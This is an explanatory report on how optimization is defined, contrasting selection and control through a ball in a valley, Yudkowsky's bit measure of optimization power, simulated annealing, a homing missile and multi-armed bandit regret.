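# Selection versus control in optimization, and whether the starting states must include the target

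## What a definition of optimization has to settle

In everyday speech, optimization means making something as good as it can be by some standard. Mathematicians use the word more narrowly, for finding the input at which a function takes its lowest or highest value. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-seeking systems, use it more broadly, for whatever pushes part of the world into a narrow range of outcomes. *Optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, describes it as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states, and notes that researchers define the word differently.

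The word "optimization" can cover very different processes. A program that minimizes a function starts from some value of x, computes f(x), moves to values that give a lower result, and finally prints one number. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on when it falls below a setting and off when it rises above. A tree grows from a seed to its full height, and keeps growing if a storm breaks off some of its branches.

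In all three cases an observer can predict the outcome but not the path to it. A forester knows roughly how tall an oak will grow but not where each branch will fork. A householder can count on 20 degrees this evening without knowing when the boiler will fire. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, offers the rule of thumb that it is useful to regard a process as optimizing when we can predict what will happen better from its goals than from its exact internal state and actions. By contrast, nobody can tell where the balls on a billiard table will stop without working out the collisions.

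The program, the thermostat and the tree resemble each other only loosely. Someone wrote the function into the program and someone set the dial on the thermostat, but Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, found no explicit target in a plant. The program can also discard a bad guess and lose only time, whereas a tree grows only once. This difference led Demski to split optimization into selection and control. Having a predictable end state is also an easy criterion to meet. Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization* extends the word "optimization" to rays of light, folded proteins and balls that come to rest in valleys. A definition has to include the tree without including everything that settles into a stable state, or else give a reason for including everything that does.

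### A ball and ten positions

A ball in a valley is enough to define the terms. The ground has ten positions, numbered from left to right. Position 4 is the valley floor, position 7 is the top of the ridge to its right, and position 10 is a deeper hollow beyond the ridge. At each time step, the ball moves to the lower of its neighbouring positions. If neither is lower than its current position, it stays put.

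| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Position one tick later | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The *state space* is the set of all states the system could be in, here the ten positions. It depends on how one describes the system. In Exploratorium's *The State Space*, a short lexicon entry on dynamics, a state is a list of numbers. The list has two numbers for a simple pendulum, its position and its velocity, and 2N for a chain of N pendulums. Tracking the ball's speed as well as its position would add a second number to each state and make the state space larger.

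A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the system passes through from a given start. The ball's trajectory from position 1 goes through 2 and 3 to 4, where the ball stays. The *starting set* contains the states in which the process is allowed to begin. If a fence lets people set the ball down only at positions 1, 2 and 3, those positions are the starting set. The *target set* contains the states that count as success, which in this example is only position 4.

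The *basin of attraction* contains every state from which the system ends up in the target set. If the target is position 4, the basin is positions 1 to 7. The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) define it exactly. Let f be the rule that takes each state to the next one, and let A be a closed set of states. A state x belongs to the basin of A if, for every neighbourhood U of A, there is a number n₀ such that the system, started at x, is inside U after n steps for every n ≥ n₀. The definition uses neighbourhoods to include systems that keep getting closer to A without reaching it. With ten separate positions, the condition is simply that the ball stays in the target from some tick onward. From position 7, this takes three ticks.

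The same notes require an attracting set to satisfy f(A) = A, so a system that is in A stays in A. The basin of an attracting set therefore always contains the set itself, so position 4 belongs to its own basin. The starting set, however, need not contain the target. For example, the starting set of positions 1, 2 and 3 lies entirely in the basin but does not include the target, position 4.

A *perturbation* is a change that something outside the system makes to its state while the process is running. If a passer-by kicks the ball from position 2 to position 6, it rolls back through 5 to 4. A kick from 2 to 8 sends it over the ridge, and it ends at 10. The fence prevents the ball from starting at 6 or 8, but a kick can put it there. The basin therefore matters even to someone who controls exactly where the ball starts, because it determines which perturbations the process recovers from. Whether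 a definition of optimization should require such recovery is disputed.

### The textbook problem

Mathematicians need very little of this vocabulary to state an optimization problem. They take a set X of options and an objective function f, a rule that gives each option a score, and ask for an option that no other option beats:

find x* in X such that f(x*) ≤ f(x) for every x in X.

Wright (2025), in *Optimization in Theory and Practice*, describes the field of optimization as minimizing a real-valued function f of many variables subject to restrictions on their values. Atzberger, in university lecture notes, calls the points that meet the restrictions feasible. Maximizing f is the same as minimizing −f.

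The problem includes neither time nor a starting state. If X is the set of ten positions and f is height, the solution is position 10, even if a ball starts at position 1 and never gets there. Position 4, where that ball stops, is called a local solution because it is lower than every other position within some distance of it, while position 10 is the global solution. The standard test for a solution doesn't depend on how the point was found either. If f is smooth and x is unrestricted, the slope at a solution must be zero in every direction, which can be checked at that point alone. If f is also convex, which for a smooth curve means that its slope never decreases from left to right, any point that passes the test is a global solution.

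A problem of this kind may also have no answer. Wright gives two ways this happens in linear programming, where the objective and the restrictions are all linear. Either no x satisfies the restrictions, or the objective can fall without limit.

The methods for solving the problem introduce starting points and time. Most algorithms are iterative. They begin at a point x₀ and generate points x₁, x₂, … that may approach a solution. Wright's analysis bounds how fast this happens. For example, if the error after k steps is at most A/k for some constant A, it is within a tolerance ε once k reaches A/ε, and A often depends on x₀. Two algorithms can start at different points, take different numbers of steps and return the same answer to the same problem.

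Time has to be added to the problem itself. *Robust-to-Dynamics Optimization* (2018) does this with a second input, a rule g that moves the chosen point after the choice is made. The task is then to find the best point among those that stay feasible forever under g. Suppose someone wants to place the ball as far to the right as possible, but position 10 is forbidden. The textbook answer is position 9. But a ball at 9 rolls to 10 on the next tick, and a ball at 8 reaches 10 a tick later, so the answer under the added requirement is position 7.

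*Order-theoretic optimization*, by Dovetail's researchers, makes a similar addition. The textbook problem has only a ranking of states from worse to better. The paper adds an ordering of moments from earlier to later, and defines a system as optimizing when its trajectory moves up the ranking of states over time. The two orderings are enough to determine whether a given trajectory goes up, but usually not which of two trajectories optimizes more strongly. That comparison requires further structure, such as a probability for each state.

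### Yudkowsky's measure

Yudkowsky had already proposed a measure with that structure in 2008, first in *Optimization* and then in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worse to better and a way of weighing them, which for a finite set can be plain counting. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that the process obtained, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. Call this share p. The optimization power, in bits, is

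log₂(1/p).

Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the process obtains the best one. Then p is 1/1,024, and since 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power, the score is 10 bits. If the process obtains the second-best outcome instead, two outcomes are at least as good, including that one, so p is 2/1,024 and the score is 9 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good, and 20 bits correspond to roughly one in a million. Yudkowsky chose a logarithm because the raw fractions soon become unmanageable. For example, randomly reordering the letters in a book would take far more than a trillion tries to match Shakespeare.

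Ties count as "at least as good". In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair (2023) ranks the eight possible results of three coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1 bit because four of the eight results have two or more heads.

A high score does not require the best possible outcome. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. It is not optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible, but almost no other arrangement of its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would be a vehicle, so its score is very high.

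If lower positions rank as better, the measure gives the ball a score of log₂(10), about 3.3 bits, at position 10. Two of the ten positions, 4 and 10, are at least as low as position 4, so p is 2/10 there and the score is about 2.3 bits. The score is the same whether the ball rolled there from position 1 or started there, because the formula has no term for the start, the path or the effort. Altair accounts for the start by subtracting the initial state's score from the final state's. Position 1 is the highest of the ten and scores 0 bits, so a ball that rolls from 1 to 4 gains about 2.3 bits. A ball that rolls from 5 to 4 gains about 0.6 bits, and one that starts at 4 and stays there gains nothing.

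Effort is harder to account for. A commenter under *Optimization* pointed out that if nobody counts evaluations, time or resources, the best algorithm is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky's essay had already partly addressed this by dividing optimization power by the resources spent and calling the result intelligence, which makes evolution a powerful optimizer with little intelligence.

Yudkowsky also meant the score to serve as evidence of an optimizer. It measures how surprising the outcome would be without one, so a large score should raise one's confidence that an optimizer is present. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that if any optimizer in the situation would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection doesn't change how the score is calculated,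 but it means the score cannot identify an optimizer unless one also knows what optimizers of that kind usually achieve.

### Which possibilities, and which starts

The score depends entirely on p, and p is a share of some total. For the ball, if the total is all ten positions, position 4 scores 2.3 bits. If the total is the seven positions of the valley, of which position 4 is the lowest, the score rises to 2.8 bits. One could also compare the result with where gravity takes a ball dropped at random on any of the ten positions. Such a ball always comes to rest at 4 or 10, both of which are at least as low as position 4, so p is 1 and the score is zero.

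Altair describes the same difficulty using space probes that land on a fog-covered planet and roll to the bottoms of its craters. The clustering is remarkable to someone who expects probes to stay where they land, but not to someone with a map of the craters. Altair accepts that the number depends on what one wants to measure against. The 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power* raises the choice of baseline as a problem and asks what exactly "a million random tries" would be tries of. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody acts or if someone takes a default action. A commenter replied that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and that finding the distribution that reflects this is "the entire problem". Demski asked what kind of space Yudkowsky's measure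 refers to. A program that can try any option has its possibilities laid out explicitly, whereas a thermostat or a tree follows a single path, and an observer has to imagine the alternatives. A definition therefore has to specify which space of possibilities it uses.

A definition of optimization must also settle where the process may begin. If people may drop the ball anywhere in the valley, the starting set includes position 4, and any run that begins there is already at the target. With the fence in place, every run begins outside the target and has to reach it. If people may place the ball only at position 4, it never moves, yet it ends where the others do. A definition based on the basin cannot distinguish these cases, because the basin is positions 1 to 7, including the target, in all of them. Using the starting set instead would distinguish them, but the definition would then have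 to specify whether that set must include the target.

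## Choosing and steering: simulated annealing and a heat-seeking missile

Simulated annealing, a method that computer programs use to search for good solutions, may start from any option, including, by luck, the best one. A heat-seeking missile always starts some distance from the aircraft it has to hit. Demski's central examples in *Selection vs Control* are simulated annealing for selection and the missile for control. The paper distinguishes them by how they proceed after starting, regardless of the starting point.

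Demski was responding to an essay about mesa-optimizers, trained programs that themselves optimize. Under the essay's definition, a system is an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Demski thought this described selection but left out control, and that people misjudge algorithms when they confuse the two. Demski's post gives examples and typical features of each, but no formal definition.

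### How annealing works

In *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983) based their method on how physicists grow crystals. Physicists melt a substance, then lower the temperature slowly and spend a long time near the freezing point. If the substance cools too fast, it becomes a glass or a crystal full of defects.

One of their problems was to divide a computer's circuits between two chips. Signals cross slowly from chip to chip, so as few as possible should have to, and each chip should hold about half the circuits. Their objective function combines the number of crossing signals with a penalty that grows with the square of the imbalance, and lower scores are better. An option is one assignment of every circuit to a chip. The program proceeds as follows:

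1. Start from some assignment, for example a random one, and set a number T, the "temperature", high.
2. Propose a small random change, such as moving one circuit to the other chip, and compute d, the amount by which it would raise the score.
3. If d is zero or negative, accept the change. If d is positive, accept it with probability exp(−d/T). To do this, draw a random number between 0 and 1 and accept if it is below exp(−d/T).
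4. Repeat this many times, then lower T a little and continue.
5. When no further changes occur, output the current assignment.

T is a setting, unrelated to heat, that determines how readily the program accepts a worse option. It has the same units as the score.

The ball in the valley shows why accepting worse options helps. It gets stuck at position 4 and never reaches the deeper hollow at position 10. Suppose an annealing program explores the same ten positions by proposing a step to the left or right. To get from 4 to the top of the ridge at 7, it has to accept rises of 1, 3 and 3. At T = 3 it accepts them with probabilities of about 0.72, 0.37 and 0.37, so if it proposes the three steps in a row, it accepts all of them about one time in ten. At T = 0.5 that chance is less than one in a million.

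But a high temperature alone is not enough. If the program runs long enough at a fixed T, the share of time it spends at each position is proportional to exp(−height/T). At T = 3, it keeps wandering off and spends only about 29% of its time at position 10. At T = 0.5, the share is about 86%, but a program that started at that temperature in the left-hand valley would probably never cross the ridge. Slow cooling lets the program cross while T is high and settle as T falls. Kirkpatrick and colleagues observed that the broad features of a solution appear at high temperatures and the details at low ones.

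They did not expect to find the single best assignment. In problems like the chip division, many options score almost equally well, so they argued there is little point in looking for the optimum.

### How a missile homes

*Overview of Missile Flight Control Systems* (Jackson, 2010) describes the loop that a homing missile repeats until it reaches its target. A sensor measures the angle of the line of sight, the straight line from the missile to the target. An estimator uses these measurements to work out how fast the line is rotating, and perhaps how the target is accelerating. A guidance law converts the estimates into steering commands, and the flight control system makes the missile follow them. The missile's motion changes its position relative to the target, and the sensor measures the new angle.

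The rotation matters because two objects are on a collision course if the distance between them shrinks while the line of sight keeps the same direction. Suppose the aircraft lies 40 degrees clockwise from north, and 42 degrees a second later. The line of sight is rotating clockwise at 2 degrees per second, so a missile that turns at three times that rate will turn clockwise at 6. If the rotation slows to 1 degree per second, the missile turns at 3, and once the rotation stops it flies straight. If the aircraft swerves, the line begins to rotate again and the missile turns with it.

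A rule of this kind is a formula that the missile can apply without comparing alternative flight paths. Demski guessed that guided missiles work this way but was unsure about real ones. Such a missile would not be an optimizer under the mesa-optimizer definition, even if it carried a simple model of the target's position. In the comments under *Selection vs Control*, one of the mesa-optimizer essay's co-authors doubted that formulas would be enough for a missile that had to pick its own target and evade countermeasures. The question stayed open, partly because nobody in the discussion had a precise definition of search.

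### The torpedo and the snake

An early general account of such loops came out of weapons research. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would use an aircraft's track to predict where the aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, that work led to a short paper that became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

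*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour by how an object and its surroundings affect each other, leaving aside the object's internal structure. It calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. The three conceded that this definition was vague, but thought the concept too useful to give up. In their view, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself, but a gun is not, because people can fire it at random.

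The torpedo steers by negative feedback, meaning that its distance from the goal at each moment controls what it does next. Some purposeful behaviour lacks such correction. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for signals from its eyes to reach its muscles in time to change the movement, so it uses information about the frog only before the strike. An unguided but well-aimed shot is similar, if one counts the gunner as part of the system.

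Rosenblueth and colleagues considered continuous feedback more effective, especially against a moving goal, but they also described how it can fail. A machine that overshoots in one direction gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further in the other direction, and swings ever more widely until it misses. As a simplified example, suppose a missile is 10 degrees off course and each correction equals k times the current error, leaving (1 − k) times that error. With k = 0.5, the error shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5 degrees. With k = 2.5, it goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5 degrees, although every correction is in the right direction. The three researchers saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more until the water spills.

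### Four features of selection

A simulated annealing program can tolerate the bad moves it makes on purpose because it has four features from Demski's description of selection that a heat-seeking missile lacks.

The program can construct and test any option in the space, where each option is an assignment of circuits to chips. It gets direct feedback on each option as a score, which does not depend on what the program tried earlier. A given assignment requires the same number of signals between the chips whether the program tests it first or ten-thousandth. Only the output matters, because nobody builds the assignments that the program discards.

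The missile flies only one of its possible paths. On the way it gets partial feedback, the rotation of the line of sight, but the full result arrives only when it hits or passes the aircraft, too late to change anything. Its earlier turns affect the value of its later ones. After a long turn in the wrong direction, there may be no remaining turn that reaches the aircraft. The fourth feature is less obvious, since people also judge a missile by whether it hits. But every turn is part of the flight that produces this result, and a wrong turn uses fuel and time that the missile cannot get back.

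Demski argues that annealing also has the first feature, even though it moves in small steps from one option to a neighbouring one. His reason is that a local search of this kind only restricts which options it considers next, while all the others stay available. A programmer can restart the annealing program from any assignment, but nobody can return a missile to an earlier point in its flight.

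The tests can also take place outside a computer. Davidmanheim (2019), in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, imagines a designer who builds each candidate rocket, watches whether it succeeds and picks the best performers. This would be extremely expensive, but it is still selection, because a failed rocket does not make the next design any better or worse. Guiding each rocket in flight, however, is control.

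Natural selection fits less well. Demski presents it as a powerful form of selection because it repeats many times what a simple filter does once. A commenter checked it against the four features and found that it has only one, direct feedback. Mutation can only modify organisms that already exist. How well an organism does depends on what else has evolved around it. And the organisms alive now matter, since there is no final output to wait for. If natural selection is selection, as Demski maintains, the four features cannot all be requirements. Demski called selection and control "clusters", which allows members to lack some typical features. He also tried out single features as definitions but did not settle on one.

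### What to compare the result with

Yudkowsky's measure requires a space of possibilities and a ranking of them, and a selection process has both. Suppose the annealing program divides 20 circuits between two chips. Each circuit can go on either chip, so there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible assignments. Swapping the contents of the two chips doesn't change an assignment's score, so the best assignment has an equally good mirror image. If no others tie with them, then p, the fraction of assignments at least as good as the output, is 2/2²⁰, and finding either one counts as 19 bits of optimization. If 1,024 assignments are at least as good as the output, it counts as 10 bits. With thousands of circuits, there are too many assignments to rank, but we can estimate p by drawing assignments at random and counting how many are at least as good as the output. If none are, the sample gives only a rough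 minimum for the number of bits.

Demski calls this situation "fairly objective". It is less so when the options vary continuously. Davidmanheim points out that the number of states then depends on how finely one divides the space. Measuring volumes instead of counting states avoids this problem, but the volumes depend on the choice of variables. For example, the same set of round pipes can take up a different share of the space if a designer describes the pipes by their cross-sectional area instead of their diameter.

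The measure also suggests a misleading picture of how optimizers work. The best of 1,024 random tries could be expected to score roughly ten bits, but annealing does not draw options at random and keep the best. In a comment under Davidmanheim's post, Demski wrote that the measure "still basically makes sense" but that the underlying model of optimization as random search does not.

The missile flies one path and has no list of options to choose from. Its target is small only relative to the paths it did not take, and an observer has to specify those paths. The wiki entry *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, describes an optimization process as one that moves the world into "otherwise-improbable states". A missile's score depends on what the observer takes "otherwise" to mean. The numbers below are invented. In each row, the missile has made the same flight and hit the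 same aircraft.

| What would have flown instead | Its chance of a hit | Bits earned by the hit |
|---|---|---|
| The same missile with its fins locked | 1 in 1,000 | about 10 |
| A well-aimed unguided shot | 1 in 8 | 3 |
| Another missile with the same guidance | 9 in 10 | about 0.15 |

The 10 bits in the first row include everything that steering adds to a missile that cannot turn. The second row counts only what feedback during the flight adds to good aim beforehand, which is what the snake relies on. The difference of 7 bits is the advantage of the well-aimed shot over the missile with locked fins. All the rows are correct, but they measure different things. Yudkowsky noticed a similar shift in how people judge solutions. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, people give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would hardly ever find it, because they take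 human ability as the starting point.

A missile can also miss, so one may want to score the decision to fire it before the result is known. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does this by averaging the score over the possible outcomes. Suppose the baseline is an unguided shot that hits 1 time in 8, and the guided missile hits 9 times in 10. A hit scores 3 bits and a miss scores zero, since every outcome is at least as good as a miss, so the guided missile averages 2.7 bits. The unguided shot averages 0.375 bits, although it adds nothing to the baseline. A comment under the post proposes a relative measure that removes this excess by subtracting the score each action would get with itself as the baseline. The unguided shot then scores zero and the guided missile about 2.6 bits.

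Another commenter objected that understanding an optimizer seems to remove the surprise used to measure its optimization. An engineer who understands the missile expects it to hit, so a hit does not surprise the engineer at all. The reply was that Yudkowsky meant how surprising the outcome would be without an optimizer. For the missile, this still depends on the choice of baseline, because there are several ways to remove the optimizer. One can lock the fins, replace the missile with an unguided shell, or suppose that nobody fires anything. In the last case, a hit has probability zero and the score is infinite.

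A controller's ranking of outcomes can also be hard to identify. The annealing program's code contains its objective function, but a controller need not represent its goal anywhere, and Demski notes that an observer may have to infer it. For example, pilots drop burning flares to draw heat-seeking missiles away. Whether a missile that hits a flare has succeeded depends on whether its goal was to hit the aircraft or the strongest source of heat.

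An observer who may choose the goal afterwards can give any process a high score. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that someone flips 30 times. Whatever sequence comes up would score 30 bits for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. In the essay, a supposed goal therefore counts only if it improves prediction, meaning that stating the goal and the optimizer's power shortens the description of what happens later. By this standard, a missile that turns towards flares in test after test has heat as its goal rather than the aircraft.

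## Slot machines: learning when every trial counts

Simulated annealing has all four of Demski's features of selection and a heat-seeking missile has none of them, so comparing the two cannot show which feature matters. A row of slot machines is a better test. A gambler can try any machine at any time, and earlier pulls do not change how well a machine pays. But with every pull on a poor machine, the gambler gives up some of what a better one would have paid.

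Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine's nickname, the "one-armed bandit". In the simplest version, each machine pays one coin or nothing, with a fixed probability that the gambler does not know. Suppose machine A has paid on three of five pulls and machine B on two of five. A looks better, but ten pulls are weak evidence. The gambler can keep pulling A, or pull B a few more times to find out whether it was just unlucky.

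### Three attempts at a boundary

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski tries three criteria for separating selection from control and finds counterexamples to each.

An ideal search program gets perfect feedback on every option, and a controller does not. To make this plausible, Demski imagines evaluations needing more and more resources. If they need none, the program can check every option and output the best. If each needs infinite resources, the program can check none and has to get a single output right without testing it, as a controller does. A commenter thought this was backwards, because people search only when they cannot work out the right action. Nobody needs to test heating schedules to warm a hot tub from 60 to 102 °F, since no schedule beats leaving the heater on until the water is warm enough. Demski replied that search is also useful when everything is known, as in chess.

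Whichever of them is right, the criterion misclassifies some selection processes and some controllers. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, changes a network in small steps that reduce its error on a small random sample of the data. This error differs from the error on all the data, so the feedback is noisy, yet Demski firmly counts the method as selection. Conversely, a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller, because it would still switch the heating on and off without trying alternatives.

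Another possible criterion is that in selection, choices don't affect which choices are available later. This is true of the annealing program but not of a game of chess, where each move determines which moves are possible afterwards. By this criterion the bandit problem is selection, because the machines stay the same whatever the gambler does. Demski nevertheless considers it control, because each pull determines whether the gambler actually gets a coin, as well as giving information about the machine.

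This suggests the programmer's distinction between offline algorithms, which are judged only by their end result, and online algorithms, which are judged by everything they do along the way. Gradient descent can make a network worse for a while before making it better. That is harmless in a laboratory but could cause problems on a website where the network is already serving customers. Demski also uses the criterion to explain a mismatch in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The field grew out of problems where every action counts, but researchers often use its methods offline to produce a finished agent.

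Demski calls this the best definition of the three, but rejects it because natural selection seems to be both selection and online. Evolution has no trial period, and organisms live and die while it runs. Some commenters instead classed natural selection as control. One said that natural selection gets far from perfect feedback and cannot go back, but granted that it tests many variants in parallel, as a selection process might.

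The counterexample is therefore only as strong as the conviction that natural selection belongs with simulated annealing. Suppose a wheat breeder grows twenty generations, sows only the seeds of the best plants each time, and sells only the last harvest. The mechanism, variation followed by culling, is the same as in a wild meadow. But the breeder's process is offline because it has a final output and the breeder can disregard the failed plants, while the meadow has no final output. We can keep the criterion if we accept that it depends on how somebody judges a process as well as on how the process works.

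### Two kinds of regret

Bandit theory makes this dependence exact with two scores for the same machines. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates them with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every assignment matters because the patients who receive a poor treatment need a good one. A cosmetics company that tests several formulas for a cream cares mainly about the one it will sell. Its measurements of skin moisture are noisy, so this is another case of selection without perfect feedback.

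Call the payout rate of the best machine μ*. Let Iₜ be the machine that the gambler pulls in round t, and μ(Iₜ) its payout rate. The cumulative regret after n pulls is the total loss from not having pulled the best machine every time:

Rₙ = (μ* − μ(I₁)) + (μ* − μ(I₂)) + … + (μ* − μ(Iₙ)).

After the last pull, the gambler recommends one machine, Jₙ. The simple regret is the shortfall of that machine alone:

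rₙ = μ* − μ(Jₙ).

Both formulas use the true payout rates, so a lucky streak on a poor machine does not reduce the regret.

Suppose there are two machines with rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and the gambler pulls each of them 50 times. The pulls on the better machine add no regret and each pull on the worse one adds 0.1, so the cumulative regret is 5. If the gambler recommends the machine that paid more often, and tosses a coin if they are tied, the recommendation is wrong about 16% of the time. The expected simple regret is 0.1 × 0.16, or 0.016. Other ways of using the 100 pulls give different results:

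| Strategy | Expected cumulative regret | Chance of a wrong recommendation | Expected simple regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull each machine 50 times and recommend the one that paid more | 5 | 16% | 0.016 |
| Pull each machine 10 times, then pull the one that paid more 80 times and recommend it | 3.6 | 33% | 0.033 |
| Toss a coin to choose a machine, pull it 100 times and recommend it | 5 | 50% | 0.05 |

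The gambler who commits to one machine after 20 pulls loses less during play than the one who splits the pulls evenly, but recommends the wrong machine twice as often. The gambler who relies on a coin toss has the same expected cumulative regret as the one who splits evenly, but learns nothing about which machine is better.

### How far the two aims conflict

A low cumulative regret does guarantee a fairly good recommendation. The gambler can pick one of the n pulls at random and recommend the machine that was played. Bubeck and colleagues point out that the expected simple regret then equals the expected cumulative regret divided by n. If the cumulative regret grows more slowly than n, the recommendation keeps improving, and the conflict between the two goals is over how fast it improves.

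For fixed payout rates, the cumulative regret of the best strategies grows like ln n. One family of strategies that achieves this, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", gives each machine an index,

average payout so far + √(α ln t / T),

where t is the current round, T is the number of times the gambler has pulled that machine, and α is a setting greater than 1. The gambler always pulls the machine with the highest index. The second term is large for machines with few pulls, so the gambler returns to each of them now and then. But over n rounds, a poor machine gets only about ln n pulls.

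Splitting the pulls evenly makes the cumulative regret grow in proportion to n, but the expected simple regret shrinks exponentially. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, Bubeck and colleagues' formula bounds the expected simple regret by 0.1 × exp(−0.01 × n/2). This bound is loose for 100 pulls, at 0.061, but falls to 0.0007 for 1,000.

Their main theorem proves that no strategy can have both advantages. Suppose a strategy keeps the expected cumulative regret below C × ε(n) for every possible set of payout rates, where ε is a fixed function of n and the constant C may depend on the rates. Take any three or more machines whose rates all differ and are all below 1. Then there are a constant D and an order of the machines for which

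expected rₙ ≥ (Δ/2) × exp(−D × ε(n)),

where Δ is the difference between the two highest rates. If ε(n) is ln n, the right-hand side is (Δ/2) × n^(−D), so the simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of n. Doubling the number of pulls then divides this bound by the same factor every time. Under exponential decline, doubling the pulls squares the factor, for example from 1/100 to 1/10,000.

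The proof relies on unlucky streaks. Suppose the best machine pays nothing at first. A gambler who wants to limit losses soon leaves it for a middling machine that does pay. If the best machine's rate is 0.6 and the gambler gives up after five pulls, the chance that all five lose is 0.4⁵, or about 1 in 100. With 50 pulls, the chance that all of them lose is about 1 in 10²⁰. If the worst machine has also paid nothing, the gambler cannot tell it from the best one, so no recommendation can be right both before and after the two machines swap places. The fewer times a strategy pulls machines that look bad, the more likely this confusion becomes.

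The proof relies on having a third machine for the gambler to turn to and on every rate being below 1, because a machine with a rate of 1 never has an unlucky streak. The order of the machines matters because a gambler who always pulls the leftmost machine has no regret of either kind if that machine is the best. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) shortens the theorem to rₙ ≥ exp(−C × Rₙ), where Rₙ is the expected cumulative regret. Taken literally, this is false for the gambler who always pulls the best machine, whose cumulative regret is 0 and whose simple regret would therefore have to be at least 1. The theorem doesn't cover the two machines in the table, but it would if a third with a rate of 0.4 were added.

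The theorem describes the long run. When Bubeck and colleagues simulated 20 machines, UCB gave better recommendations than even splitting for moderate numbers of pulls. An even split gives each machine only a twentieth of the pulls, while UCB soon concentrates on the most promising ones. Even splitting eventually does better, but often only when the simple regret is too small for a computer to measure accurately. For a realistic number of trials, a strategy designed to limit losses along the way can therefore be better at finding the best machine.

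Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, work out the constants for a finite number of pulls. In one of their examples, a company is testing ten vaccines. Suppose the best one succeeds at least 10 percentage points more often than any other, and the company wants at most a 1% chance of choosing a wrong one, whatever the success rates are. By their formula, for some success rates it must expect a cumulative regret of at least 36, meaning 36 fewer successes than if everyone had received the best vaccine. Reducing the allowed chance of error to 0.1% raises this minimum by about 26.

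*Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) reports no fundamental trade-off between simple and cumulative regret. This is compatible with Bubeck and colleagues' theorem because the two results concern different cases. The theorem applies when the payout rates are fixed and n grows. One can also fix n and consider the worst possible rates for K machines. The best guarantee for cumulative regret is then of the order of √(Kn). Dividing by n gives √(K/n), which is also the order of the best guarantee for simple regret. A strategy that is optimal for cumulative regret can therefore also achieve optimal simple regret, up to a constant factor. The reverse does not hold, because splitting the trials evenly comes close to the best guarantee for simple regret, but its cumulative regret grows in proportion to n. With these worst-case rates, the difference between the machines shrinks as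 n grows, so the gambler never reaches the stage at which splitting evenly is the better strategy.

The conflict can take another form when trying one option also gives information about others. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) studies a case where the chance of a reward depends on features that the options share. An option with a low reward can then be very informative, but methods designed for cumulative regret fail to take advantage of this.

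### One row of machines, two problems

The application to Demski's distinction is this report's own, since Bubeck and colleagues wrote a decade before *Selection vs Control*. That post treats the bandit only as a control problem, and it is one under cumulative regret, where every pull counts. Under simple regret it becomes a selection problem, because poor pulls don't matter as long as the recommendation is good. The machines, pulls and feedback can be identical in both cases, so none of them separates selection from control here. This supports the offline/online criterion and Demski's suggestion that the two terms may describe kinds of analysis more than kinds of object.

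The theorem also implies that the choice of score matters. Someone who judges even splitting by its cumulative regret will call it wasteful, although it gives better recommendations than UCB in the long run. Demski complained that people make this kind of error when they confuse selection with control.

But the theorem does not divide problems into two classes. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (Qin and Russo, 2024) studies an experimenter who assigns treatments to one person after another, may stop at any time, and then gives one treatment to everyone else. Each assignment carries a penalty, which can differ between the experiment and the period after it. If the penalty is always the regret, the experimenter minimizes cumulative regret over the whole population. If every assignment during the experiment carries the same penalty, the task is to find the best treatment quickly. Many other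 penalties lie between these extremes. In a simulation with six treatments and 100 million people, compromising between the two goals by changing one setting of a standard algorithm made the experiment far shorter with a negligible effect on total regret.

Cumulative regret also captures only part of what makes a missile a controller. A missile's turns use up fuel and change which paths remain open, whereas the hundredth pull of a slot machine has the same odds as the first. Simple regret doesn't capture Demski's feeling that selection differs from control roughly as a map differs from the territory, with selection comparing options in a model and control acting in the world. The cosmetics company is selecting, even though it tests its creams on real skin rather than in a model.

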